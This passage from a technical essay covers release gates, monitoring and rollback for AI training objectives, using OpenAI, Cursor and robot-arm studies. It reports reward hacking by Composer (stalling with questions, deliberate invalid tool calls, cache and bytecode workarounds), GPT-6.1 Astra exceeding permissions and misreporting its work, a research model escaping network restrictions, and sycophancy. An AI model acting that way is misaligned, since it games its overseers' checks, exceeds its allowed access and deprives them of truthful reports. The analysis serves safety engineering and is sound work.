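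A better approach is to keep the A/B test but have people or a separately trained grader read a random sample of answers from each group and count those that omit a serious weakness. This works even if users don't notice the fault. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes using A/B traffic in this way. Automated monitors checked the reasoning of GPT-5.2 Thinking in large samples of pre-release traffic and flagged it as deceptive 1.6 per cent of the time, significantly less often than for GPT-5.1.

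### What OpenAI changed afterwards

In its May 2025 account, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour such as hallucination, deception and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. Previously, the tests that could block a launch had mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, while tests for hallucination and deception had mostly been used to track progress. OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests to the deployment process, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its offline tests and A/B experiments, and sometimes run an opt-in "alpha" phase. It said it would announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

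Later system cards, the safety reports that accompany OpenAI's models, show that the company acted on part of this. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in October, introduced tests for unhealthy emotional reliance on ChatGPT and for poor responses to signs of delusion or mania. OpenAI also ran the tests on the default model it had launched on 15 August, before they existed. That model gave acceptable answers 50.7 per cent of the time on emotional reliance and 27.3 per cent on mental health, compared with 97.6 and 92.6 per cent for the model that replaced it on 3 October. OpenAI built the tests from cases that its existing models handled badly, so the low scores do not represent ordinary use, but they show that a large weakness can go unmeasured until someone writes a test for it.

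OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (November 2025) reports measurements of these harms taken both offline and during the A/B tests. OpenAI warns that the error bars are wide because the harms are very rare and the tests were small, and says that it continues measuring after launch.

Offline evaluation and A/B testing did not always agree. On emotional reliance, GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor offline but better in the A/B test, with high statistical confidence. GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than the October model offline and probably online too, though it still did better than the August model. OpenAI disclosed these results and released both models. A decline in a behaviour that can block a launch therefore doesn't always block it, and the card gives no threshold for when it would. Because GPT-5.1 Instant did worse than one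 earlier model but better than another, a rule against "regression" also needs to name the version used for comparison.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

OpenAI released five major personality and helpfulness updates to GPT-4o in about a year. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, describes a process that can release a new version of the company's coding model, Composer, several times a day.

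Each cycle begins with billions of tokens of interaction between users and the current checkpoint. Cursor turns the users' responses into reward signals and uses them to adjust the model's weights, producing a new checkpoint. It then runs the new checkpoint on a set of evaluations, including its own CursorBench, and deploys it if it finds no significant regressions. The whole cycle takes about five hours, which is short enough that the training data come from the same model Cursor is updating, or nearly the same one. This makes the training more reliable.

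The policy changes every five hours. The rules that turn user behaviour into reward can stay the same for many cycles, until an engineer edits them. The post does not say whether Cursor gives those edits their own release numbers. Without separate numbers, a team investigating a change in behaviour would have to find one edit to the reward among dozens of routine checkpoints.

Cursor reports an A/B test in which the process improved Composer 1.5. The model's edits remained in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and latency, the delay before a response, fell by 10.3 per cent. The post gives no sample sizes, margins of error or starting values, so a reader can't tell how certain or large these gains are. The first two measures, unlike latency, also seem close to what the reward is made from, since Cursor trains on users' responses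 and derives part of the reward from the model's edits. If so, they have the same weakness as votes in a test of an approval reward.

The share of edits that users keep can rise when the model does less. Suppose a model makes one edit for each of 80 easy tasks and 20 risky ones, and users keep 90 per cent of the easy edits and half of the risky ones. They keep 82 of the 100 edits. If the model stops attempting the risky tasks, users keep 72 of its 80 edits, so the rate rises from 82 to 90 per cent although the model has finished ten fewer tasks.

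Something like this happened when Cursor trained Composer. Part of the reward depended on edits, and Composer received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Some of those questions were useful, but the reward never made asking another question worse than attempting the edit. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the behaviour. It says editing rates would otherwise have fallen steeply.

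The other fault was in the data rule mentioned earlier, under which Cursor discarded invalid tool calls, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to avoid a penalty by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples. In the post, Cursor does not say how it found this fault, and it does not credit the evaluation gate with stopping either fault.

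Jackson and colleagues admit that training a model on real use increases the risk of reward hacking, meaning behaviour that earns reward without doing what the designers wanted. But they argue that reward hacking is also harder to get away with, because real users want their work done and will object, whereas a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it produces a better model by definition.

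That condition fails in a reward hack. The broken tool calls may well have annoyed users, but their annoyance could not affect the reward because the data rule discarded those examples. The clarifying questions continued until someone looked at the editing rate. With GPT-4o, users voted in favour of the fault. Real users probably help with failures they notice and dislike at once, such as code that won't run. They help much less when a fault pleases them, when they can't see it, or when the system doesn't use their complaints.

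Developers can also catch models exploiting simulated training tasks without relying on real users. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a later model that found ways around its synthetic coding tasks. Asked to rebuild a deleted function, it recovered the function's signature from a leftover cache file. In another task, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct part of a library. Cursor found both workarounds with automated monitoring tools. It also says that existing benchmarks don't capture communication style and effort well. A release gate made only of benchmarks may therefore miss regressions in those qualities.

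A five-hour release cycle leaves little time to gather evidence that accumulates slowly. A one-week holdout study would span more than 30 possible releases, and many of them could each introduce a loss too small for the gate to detect.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, a release OpenAI refused

In September 2026 OpenAI again had mixed results to weigh, and this time it decided against release. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the company had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also tended to do more than it had permission to do, without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and telling users about its work.

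Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult, and describes a choice between making the model more persistent and keeping it from doing unsafe or unauthorised things. An average over all these qualities might have favoured release. With GPT-4o, the main evidence against launching was a feeling among some testers, but OpenAI had tests for the behaviours that worried it in GPT-6.1 Astra, so it could decide against release without overruling its own measurements.

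OpenAI hasn't said what part the model's objective played. The model's greater persistence and weaker respect for limits could have come from a reward for finishing tasks gaining influence relative to a penalty for exceeding permission, but different training tasks or a more capable base model could also explain them. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI planned to keep the base model and train it further with reinforcement learning, which fits any of these explanations.

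GPT-6.2 Astra, the next version to reach the public, launched on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes the finding in its system card that it performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. Concerns about honest reporting were one reason for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, so OpenAI evidently accepted some decline in it for GPT-6.2 Astra. Without a published pass mark, outsiders can't tell whether the decline was smaller this time or the standard had changed.

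Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, judged most early user feedback to be negative, though he was a commentator collecting opinions, not running a survey. He thought the model was very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which might not match what the user meant. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the new models very smart but said the company had more work to do to make them nice to work with.

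### Choosing what to monitor and when to raise the alarm

As with sorting the tests, the operator should choose what to monitor before the release. The release record already lists the first group of measures. The second group should include at least one measure that doesn't feed into the reward. To find the third, the operator asks how the policy could avoid being scored on each reward component. Cursor could have put alarms on the share of broken tool calls and the share of tasks that ended without an edit. For the heating controller, a set of alarms might look like this.

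| Quantity | Expected after release 8 | Alarm | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy use, adjusted for weather | Up 6 to 10 per cent | Outside 3 to 13 per cent after two weeks | Stop the rollout and investigate |
| Formerly cold rooms at nine o'clock | At least 80 per cent reach 19 degrees | Below 70 per cent after ten cold mornings | Stop the rollout and check the loaded weights |
| Rooms above 23 degrees | None | One reading that a second thermometer confirms | Return that building to release 7 |
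| Share of occupants who answer surveys | No change | Up or down by a fifth after three weeks | Read the ratings room by room before retraining on them |

The first alarm goes off if energy use rises too much or too little, since no rise at all may mean the new weight hasn't taken effect. The third alarm has no waiting period, because a rare and serious fault may never produce enough cases for a statistical test.

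To set the other thresholds, the operator needs to know how much each quantity varies when nothing has changed. The operator can measure this by randomly dividing the buildings into two groups, running release 7 in both for a few weeks, and recording how much each quantity differs between the groups. A threshold inside that range will trigger constant false alarms.

Frequent checks cause false alarms as well. An operator who checks 20 quantities every day for two weeks makes 280 comparisons. If each has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, there will be about 14 false alarms, and the staff will soon ignore them. Keeping the chance of any false alarm to about 10 per cent would require a threshold so strict that each check crosses it by accident only once in 2,800 times, which would make it slow to detect real faults. It is usually better to put alarms on a few quantities and have someone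 read the rest once a week.

A person or a program must also have the authority to act on an alarm. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to work offline got around its network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, Mint reports, but the training run did not stop until about two and a half hours later. If a boiler room sets off the controller's 23-degree alarm at three in the morning, the building will stay too hot until the head of building operations wakes up, unless the release record allows the controller to return to release 7 on its own.

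## Rolling back an objective

If the heating controller is a planner, someone can quickly return it to release 7 by changing the discomfort weight from 2 back to 1 and restoring critic 7. A trained policy keeps its new behaviour until someone changes the policy too.

### Why the old reward does not bring back the old behaviour

In the business-plan example, the share of flattering answers rose from 8 to 73 per cent under strong optimisation (β = 0.01). If the operator only lowers the approval weight from 0.3 back to 0.25, the share stays at 73 per cent.

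Further training under the restored weight will reduce it, but the result depends on which model the training penalises departures from. If that is the original model, which gave the two answers equally often, the ideal result is 8 per cent again. If it is the latest model, the odds of flattery start at about 2.7 to 1, and training multiplies them by exp((0.675 − 0.700)/0.01), or 0.082. The new odds are 0.22 to 1, a flattering share of 18 per cent. A second round of the same kind would take the share below 2 per cent, well under the earlier 8 per cent, so the same reward can produce quite different policies depending on the training history.

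Real training may not reach even these values, because it can reinforce only the answers that the model produces. Suppose the model now gives the candid answer only once in a thousand attempts, and training samples 16 answers to each prompt and favours the best. A candid answer will appear for only about 1.6 per cent of prompts, so the old reward cannot reinforce candour on the rest.

### What has to go back together

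Lonkar describes an agent's configuration as its model, prompts, persistent memory, tools, orchestration logic and governance constraints. A system that keeps learning also has parts that affect its behaviour only when training resumes, and the operator has to restore these as well as the configuration.

| Part | If it stays on the new version | How to restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The behaviour stays as the new reward trained it | Load the saved checkpoint |
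| Critic | A planner mixes the old and new objectives | Load the matching critic |
| Optimiser state | The first training steps continue in the direction of the new reward | Save it with the checkpoint, or reset it |
| Stored experience | Training learns from scores that the new reward assigned | Recompute the scores from logged components |
| Normalisation | The old reward acts with the wrong strength | Load the saved constants and running averages |
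| Persistent memory | Notes from the new version go on influencing outputs | Restore a snapshot and deal with the notes' sources |

The optimiser state consists of running averages of recent adjustments, which the training software uses to choose the size and direction of the next adjustment. It matters only if the operator continues training after the rollback.

Stored experience is a larger problem for systems that learn from their own past actions. Forty buildings that each make 96 decisions a day produce 53,760 records in two weeks. The temperatures and valve settings in those records are still correct, but the penalties are out of date. For example, release 8 gave a cold room on the low setting a penalty of 8, and release 7 would have given it 5. If the log holds energy (2) and discomfort (3) separately, a script can recompute the penalty. If it holds only the total, the script can't,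 because the 8 could also have come from 4 units of energy and 2 of discomfort, which release 7 would have scored as 6.

Normalisation can also undo a rollback. Many training systems divide each reward by a running estimate of how much rewards vary. If the estimate from the new release is twice the old one, restoring the old reward without the old estimate halves every score, which has the same effect as doubling β. In the business-plan example, training from the original model would then produce a model that gives flattering answers 22 per cent of the time instead of 8.

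Qin and colleagues report that restoration was incomplete in their own robot study. Each skill module kept a history of its rewards so that it could revert if retraining made it worse. When the researchers restored an earlier snapshot, their software did not rebuild this history. It could therefore compare the module's next retrained version with a score from the version they had just removed.

Deleted memory may come back. *Safe Personal RSI* (2026) describes a test of Kicker, a personal health assistant, in which the developers deleted an entry about a travel itinerary from the assistant's memory and confirmed that it was gone from the database. After 11 idle minutes, an entry reappeared. The system could extract the fact again because the source material and conversation history were still available. The test didn't cover Kicker's more thorough deletion procedure, which clears summaries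 and cancels pending background work. Similarly, a flattering model might have noted that a user "prefers enthusiastic feedback". If the operator deletes the note but keeps the conversations it came from, the restored model may write it again.

### What cannot go back

Lonkar points out that restoring a configuration does not undo irreversible actions in the outside world. Gas has been burnt, emails have been sent, and someone may have put their savings into a business plan. The operator may owe anyone affected a correction, which is separate work from restoring the software.

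A rollback doesn't restore people's habits either. Occupants who started to dress lightly under release 8 will find release 7 colder than they did before, and their complaints may outnumber those that prompted the change. Qin and colleagues note that reverting a learned module, unlike reverting an ordinary service, may not restore a known good state, because how well the old parameters work depends on the environment, which may have changed since training.

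Data that the operator has already shared is the hardest to trace. Another team may have trained a model on the new version's outputs, or a contractor may have copied the ratings, and deleting the operator's copy of the data would not remove that model or the contractor's copy.

### Restoring, retraining or patching

An operator who finds a fault in a trained policy can restore the old checkpoint, train the current policy further on the old objective, or leave the weights unchanged and add instructions.

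| Response | Speed | Completeness | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the old checkpoint | Minutes to a day, if the checkpoint is ready to load | The old policy returns exactly, though its users and inputs may have changed | Everything the policy has learned since, good or bad |
| Train forward under the old objective | Days or weeks, including new tests | Approximate, and dependent on the starting point | Computing time, and continued exposure to the fault unless the operator takes the policy out of use |
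| Patch with instructions | Minutes to hours | Only where the policy receives and follows the instructions | Little at first, though a broad instruction can suppress useful behaviour |

These responses can be used in sequence. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt on the Sunday night, then spent about 24 hours on a full rollback.

The main drawback of restoring a checkpoint is that it discards what the policy has learned since. Suppose the heating policy trained under release 8 through January, when contractors insulated two of the buildings, and it learned that those rooms now hold their heat. The release 7 checkpoint dates from December, so it will overheat those rooms until it learns this again. A language model may lose recent facts, error corrections and support for new tools. The GPT-4o update had included fresher data, so returning to the earlier version presumably lost that data too.

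A planner with a separate world model can avoid much of this loss, because the operator can restore the old weights and critic and keep the newer world model, provided they still work together. In a trained policy, the same parameters hold the knowledge and the preferences, so the operator can't roll back one without the other. Training the current policy forward on the old objective keeps more of the knowledge, but it produces a new candidate that needs the full set of regression tests, even though its objective has an old version number.

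Operators can lose less in a rollback by releasing changes to the objective separately from updates to knowledge. If the January data went into one release and the new weight into the next, rolling back the second release would remove the weight but keep the data.

The evidence suggests that a repair to an instruction has to cover the whole fault. In *Safe Personal RSI*, the Kicker team gave assistants deliberately risky instructions, such as to share requested mailbox details and stop asking questions, and then tried to repair the instructions without changing the model's weights. With the risky instructions, the assistant running on GPT-5.6 Luna committed a violation in 9 of 84 attacks. A repair written by a language model and a broad handwritten rule about the owner's authority each reduced this to zero and raised the share of runs in which the assistant completed the task safely from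 90 to 100 per cent.

In tests with a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, and stronger attacks, a narrow rule prevented far fewer violations than a broader repair. The risky instructions led to violations in 58 of 84 runs. Adding a rule against sharing passwords and verification codes reduced the number to 56, and the broader repair, which the team had developed on another model, reduced it to 15. In a separate experiment, the team tried to repair updates by adding standard clauses from a template, but none of the 20 attempts passed verification. Two fixed the confirmed failures but made the assistant less useful.

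These faults came from the instructions. A tendency in the weights is probably harder to restrain with an instruction, because training still favours the behaviour in every context the instruction doesn't cover.

### A gate and a rollback trigger on simulated robots

Automatic rollback needs a rule for when to act. Qin and colleagues tested one such rule, alongside a release gate, on a task in which two simulated robot arms fit a peg into a hole. They ran 13 rounds of training with each of four random seeds. In rounds 5, 8 and 11, they damaged the newly trained candidate by adding random noise to its parameters. Each of three deployment rules therefore faced 12 regressions.

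| Rule | How it works | Regressions caught | Average drop in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | Runs candidate and incumbent on 30 held-out episodes each, and deploys the candidate if its average reward is within 10 per cent of the incumbent's | 12 of 12, before deployment | None |
| Rollback trigger | Deploys everything, then restores the previous version if reward falls more than 15 per cent below the median of the last three rounds | 9 of 12, after deployment | 17.6 per cent |
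| Neither | Deploys everything | None | 14.5 per cent |

The researchers explain that the gate's perfect score is weaker evidence than it appears, because they calibrated the noise so that a damaged version would reduce performance by well over the gate's 10 per cent margin. The measured reductions ranged from 16.0 to 36.4 per cent, so the calibration nearly guaranteed a rejection rate close to 100 per cent.

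Qin and colleagues consider the gate's drawbacks more informative. It rejected 22.5 per cent of the candidates that nobody had deliberately damaged, with rates of 0, 0, 40 and 50 per cent for the four seeds. They do not call these rejections false alarms, because ordinary training can also make a policy worse and they had no independent record of which candidates were improvements. The gate also required 60 extra episodes in every round.

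The trigger's three misses all came from one seed, where it measured drops of 9.5, 6.0 and 13.4 per cent, all below its 15 per cent threshold. With the other three seeds it caught every regression, and it never fired on an undamaged version. Because the misses cluster, Qin and colleagues treat the 12 regressions as four observations, one for each seed. They also tested the trigger with different amounts of noise. It never fired at the milder levels, which caused drops of less than 15 per cent, so an operator who sets such a threshold accepts any single drop below it.

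Rollback did not shorten recovery in this experiment. Reward returned to its earlier level after about 0.9 rounds both with and without the trigger, although in one of the 12 cases without it, reward did not recover during the period measured. Rollback probably made no difference because the damage was random and the reward was sound, so the next round of training repaired the policy anyway. If the objective is at fault, the next round will make the problem worse, so rolling back is much better than waiting. Both rules also relied on the task reward to detect the damage. An operator who has just changed the reward needs a separate measure for the trigger, for the same reason as at the gate.

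### When the rollback itself fails

A system may fail to recover even when the rollback trigger fires correctly. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) deployed upgraded skills on a simulated robot arm, then disturbed it with sensor noise, a shift in the distribution of objects, delayed actuators, or all three at once. Over five random seeds with 48 rollback attempts each, 79.6 per cent of attempts succeeded. The success rate was between 78 and 82 per cent for each of the four kinds of disturbance.

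In the study, a triggered rollback counts as a success if it restores a safe, operational state, even if the robot does its task less well than before. The researchers report that task success recovered only partially, possibly because the old version had to work with the same noisy sensors and slow actuators as the new one. The rollback success rate leaves out cases where the monitor should have triggered a rollback but didn't.

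About one triggered rollback in five failed, even in a simulator that can restore an earlier state instantly. A real robot arm might be holding an object or pressing against a surface when the rollback begins, and would first have to move to a safe position. The researchers say instant restoration makes the problem too easy. They say a rollback can fail because of corrupted state, mismatched dependencies, a late trigger or the loss of conditions for a safe stop, but they don't report how many failures each caused.

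They propose checking, before a new version is activated, that a rollback will still be possible. The system checks that the old version can still load, that its fallback connections are valid, and that the monitor can still detect the signs of failure. In one of their examples, an upgraded grasping skill succeeds more often but drops an alignment check that the rollback procedure relied on. They estimate that the success rate would fall to 58.3 per cent without the recovery check, but they calculated this from the full system's logs and did not rerun the experiment.

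An update to the objective can break rollback by changing the data that the old release has to read. If release 8 of the heating controller starts storing discomfort ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 and release 7 uses a scale from 0 to 10, the old reward model will load without an error but misread every new rating. The release gate should therefore include a test that runs the old release on data produced by the new one.

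### OpenAI's goblins

The effects of a reward can also outlast both the reward and the model it trained. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) traces a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins through several models. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar in conversation. OpenAI investigated its verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent and "gremlin" by 52 per cent, which did not seem especially alarming at the time.

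Mentions of the creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that they were concentrated among users who had selected a personality called "Nerdy". This personality produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of "goblin", which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI then compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same tasks that contained neither word. The reward component that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. It gave higher scores to the outputs with creatures in 76.2 per cent of the audited datasets. This figure measures how consistent the preference was across datasets, but not how large it was.

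The component applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same relative proportion in samples without the prompt as in samples with it. OpenAI concludes from this that the behaviour learned with the prompt transferred to responses without it. It does not report a training run without the component, which would have tested this explanation more directly.

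The habit also spread through reused outputs. The reward favoured a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers mentioned creatures, so the model mentioned them more often. Some of its outputs then became examples for supervised fine-tuning, which made the model still more likely to mention creatures. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

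In mid-March, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins and gremlins less often, because users could no longer select the prompt that led to most of the mentions. OpenAI also removed the reward component and filtered creature words from the training data, which could affect only later training. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It launched without the Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did after the retirement.

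GPT-5.5 is therefore evidence of how a reward's effects can enter a later model. OpenAI removed the reward too late for that model, so its behavior doesn't show that the removal failed. Testing the removal would require a model trained entirely afterwards, on filtered data, and the post gives no measurements for one.

To curb GPT-5.5's habit of mentioning goblins and other creatures, OpenAI used an instruction in its coding tool, Codex. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction began "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and allowed exceptions only where a creature was clearly relevant. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's 'goblin' problem* (2026) reports that users first noticed the habit when they ran the model through OpenClaw, a separate agent tool. The Codex instruction may never reach the model there. For users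 who want the goblin references back, OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, so the tendency evidently remained in the model.

Goblins are unusually easy to trace because a text search finds them, though someone still had to separate the tics from legitimate mentions of frogs. An operator trying to remove the effects of an approval reward could not search for flattery in the same way. It would help to label every stored output with the objective release in force when the model produced it. If release 8 turns out to be faulty, the operator can then find all the training data that came from it and withhold it from the next model until someone has checked it.

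### Rehearsing a rollback

The operator should rehearse the rollback before the new objective reaches most users, and the canary is a convenient time to do it. After the two trial buildings have run release 8 for a week, the operator returns them to release 7 using only the release record and the stored files. Someone other than the engineer who made the change should do this, because that engineer may remember a step that the record leaves out.

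The rehearsal should run long enough to reveal failures that appear late. A restored policy can behave correctly until training resumes and it learns from wrongly scored experience, so the operator should run at least one training update on a copy of the restored system and then test the copy again. The operator should also allow time for background jobs to run. The Kicker team would have thought the deletion had worked if they had stopped watching after ten minutes. Someone should time the rollback from the alarm until the last building is running the old version, and at least one rehearsal should start at night without warning.

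The operator needs several kinds of evidence that the rollback worked. The simplest is that the hash of every loaded part matches the record for release 7. The operator can also give the restored system a fixed set of saved inputs and compare its outputs with release 7's original outputs. A planner with the same world model should produce identical valve settings, but a language model's answers will vary, so the operator has to compare how often each kind of answer occurs.

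A small test will rarely find a significant difference between those rates, so the absence of one doesn't show that the rollback worked. The operator can apply Lonkar's rule for protected capabilities here too, with its stated permitted loss. Suppose the original model flattered in 8 per cent of cases and the operator will accept up to 12 per cent after the rollback. If the restored model flatters in 4 of 50 test cases, the observed rate is also 8 per cent, but the approximate upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is 14 per cent, so the test can't confirm success. If it flatters in 45 of 500, the observed rate rises to 9 per cent, but the upper limit is about 11 per cent, so the rollback passes.

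The operator also has to check that the original problem has stopped in real use, and that the rollback stopped it rather than a change in the weather. If the fault isn't dangerous, the operator can first return a random half of the buildings to release 7 and compare them with the rest for a few days. If the fault is dangerous, there is no time for this comparison, and the operator should return every building at once.

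The same measurements should continue through the next training run and into the next model. After OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, its employees began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex and immediately noticed the model's references to goblins.

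## When the world model changes and the objective does not

A gate on objective releases runs only when someone proposes a new objective, but in a planner that keeps learning about the world, the objective's effect can change without a proposal. The planner's cost function may take the world model's internal variables as input instead of sensor readings, and retraining the world model can change what those variables represent. The cost function then penalises something different, even though its code, weights and release number are the same. The operator may regard the retraining as routine maintenance, because nobody has changed the cost function and the new world model predicts better than the old one.

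### A rotated representation

Suppose a warehouse robot's encoder reduces each scene to two numbers, hazard and brightness, and the cost is the first number. Retraining then rotates this representation by 30 degrees, but the cost is still defined as the first number, which is now 0.87 × hazard − 0.5 × brightness. The second number becomes 0.5 × hazard + 0.87 × brightness.

| Scene | Hazard, brightness | Cost before retraining | Cost after retraining | Cost after rotating the weights too |
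|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark hazard | 1, 0 | 1 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Bright hazard | 1, 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 1 |
| Dark, no hazard | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bright, no hazard | 0, 1 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |

A bright hazard now has a cost of 0.37 instead of 1, so a rule that blocks any action with a cost above 0.5 would let it through. Because a planner selects low-cost actions, the negative cost in the last row will also lead the robot to choose well-lit aisles, which nobody intended. The robot can also cut the cost of a dark hazard by more than half by switching on a lamp.

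This can happen even when the world model's predictions improve. The rotated numbers contain the same information as the old ones, and the parts of the model that make predictions can learn to undo the rotation. Training the model to predict doesn't require it to represent hazard in the first number.

The operator can restore the old scores by rotating the cost weights in the same way, from (1, 0) to (0.87, 0.5). For the bright hazard, the cost is then 0.87 × 0.37 + 0.5 × 1.37, which rounds to 1. To find the rotation, the operator runs the same recorded scenes, which need no labels, through both encoders and fits the map that turns one set of numbers into the other.

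### When categories merge or split

This repair works because a rotation loses no information, but some other changes do lose information. Suppose the heating controller's discomfort penalty is 1 for a cold occupied room and 0 for a cold empty room. The old encoder recognised people who were sitting still. The new one relies on movement, so it gives a cold room with a motionless reader the same internal state as a cold empty room. No choice of weights can then give the two rooms different penalties. If a quarter of the cold rooms with that state are occupied, the average of the correct penalties is 0.25. Using that average would leave readers cold and waste heat on empty rooms.

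Retraining can also split a category. Suppose the old encoder had a single state for "occupied", and the new one separates people at their desks from cleaners who pass through for five minutes. The operator can reproduce the old behaviour by giving both states the old cost, but the old objective treated them alike only because the encoder couldn't distinguish them. The operator now has to decide whether a passing cleaner justifies heating a room, which can't be calculated from the old objective.

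### Ontological crises and model splintering

An agent's ontology is its model of the environment. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, by Peter de Blanc, considers what happens when an agent replaces the ontology in which its designers defined its goal, which he calls an ontological crisis. One of his examples is an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model that doesn't refer to atoms, it has no obvious way to evaluate a state of the world.

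His proposal keeps the old utility function U, which assigns a value to each state of the old model, and translates new states into old ones. A map φ gives, for each new state s, a probability for each old state t. The value of the new state is then the average

U_new(s) = Σ_t φ(t | s) × U(t)

De Blanc chooses φ using only the behavior of the two models, and adds a second map from the old model back to the new one. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the result of an action there, and translates the prediction back, it should get nearly what the new model predicts. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should agree about what the agent's sensors will register. A search program adjusts both maps to minimize the total mismatch.

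He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. The best of ten searches matched each new end with the corresponding old end, the new second location with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle location almost equally between the old second and third. The right-hand end therefore has a utility of 1 and every other location has 0, as the designers would presumably want. If the goal had been to stand in the old second location, the new middle location would have a utility of about 0.5, and it is much less clear that the designers would want that.

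De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it isn't computationally tractable for large models. Another weakness is that φ matches states that behave alike, but people may not value those states alike. For a robot that only carries bottles, a bottle of medicine and one of water may behave the same way, although the difference matters a great deal to a patient.

Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of the work on riggable learning processes, describes a broader problem he calls model splintering. In a post formalising the idea, he defines a model by a set of features, a set of environments and a probability distribution. A goal splinters when moving from one imperfect model to another undermines it or makes it ambiguous. Armstrong thinks researchers should study that move directly instead of comparing each model with an ideal one. An idealised agent that weighs every possible model of the world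 could go from classical to quantum physics by ordinary updating, and nothing in its algorithm would mark the change as unusual.

A commenter objected that Armstrong was combining two problems. A classifier trained on black cats and white dogs will mislabel a white cat even though the classifier's features haven't changed. That error comes from new inputs, whereas retraining can change what the features mean for familiar inputs. An operator can look for the first problem by monitoring inputs but has to test each retrained encoder to find the second.

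The meaning of a side-effect penalty can also change with the world model. The penalty compares the predicted result of an action with a default world, such as one in which the system does nothing. Naiff and Goel point out in *Low-impact agency* (2023) that the world model computes both sides of this comparison, so learning more about the world can change what counts as an impact. Their human parallel is someone who loses their faith and stops regarding private blasphemy as a serious act. Naiff and Goel also warn that a system able to alter its own world model has an incentive to make itself believe that its actions change little. In 2023 they found the literature on both problems lacking.

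### Can an immutable cost read changing variables?

The same difficulty came up in the comments under Byrnes's criticism of LeCun. Byrnes had imagined a cost model that scores video frames. A commenter replied that in LeCun's design the intrinsic cost seems to read the world model's latent (internal) variables. Byrnes answered that self-supervised learning keeps changing those variables, and that he was confused about how an immutable module could use them.

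The exchange also raised a problem with labels. People can judge what a video frame shows, but latent variables may also encode how the system is thinking about the scene. If someone is physically comfortable but distressed, the right label could depend on whether the system is considering the comfort or the distress. One suggestion was to train separate networks to translate latent states into readable text. The commenter who wanted the higher levels of the world model fixed within each version thought those levels might need to stay nearly constant for five years. That would protect the cost, but an agent with a five-year-old picture of the world would be much less useful.

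LeCun's position has a better defence, because the simplest terms of his intrinsic cost could read a sensor directly. A battery gauge's reading doesn't depend on the world model, so relearning the world model doesn't change the cost assigned to an empty battery. The critic has to be retrained on the new variables, but the gauge still supplies the true cost to train it on. Something similar seems to happen in people, since burns still hurt in adulthood even though our concepts have changed enormously since infancy.

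Existing systems use this approach. *Adaptive World Models* (Gospodinov, Shaj and colleagues, 2024) builds on Dreamer, a series of agents that learn by imagining outcomes in a world model. Training alternates between learning the representation and learning behaviour, and the representation has to predict the agent's rewards as well as its observations. The part that predicts reward from the internal variables can therefore adjust as they change.

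This depends on a source of reward outside the world model. LeCun also wants the objective to include terms for things such as joy in nearby people, which no gauge measures. The cost for these terms has to be computed from learned variables, and when those variables change, no incoming signal corrects the cost. So Byrnes's question has a good answer for the battery term but not for the social terms.

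### Experiments with frozen probes

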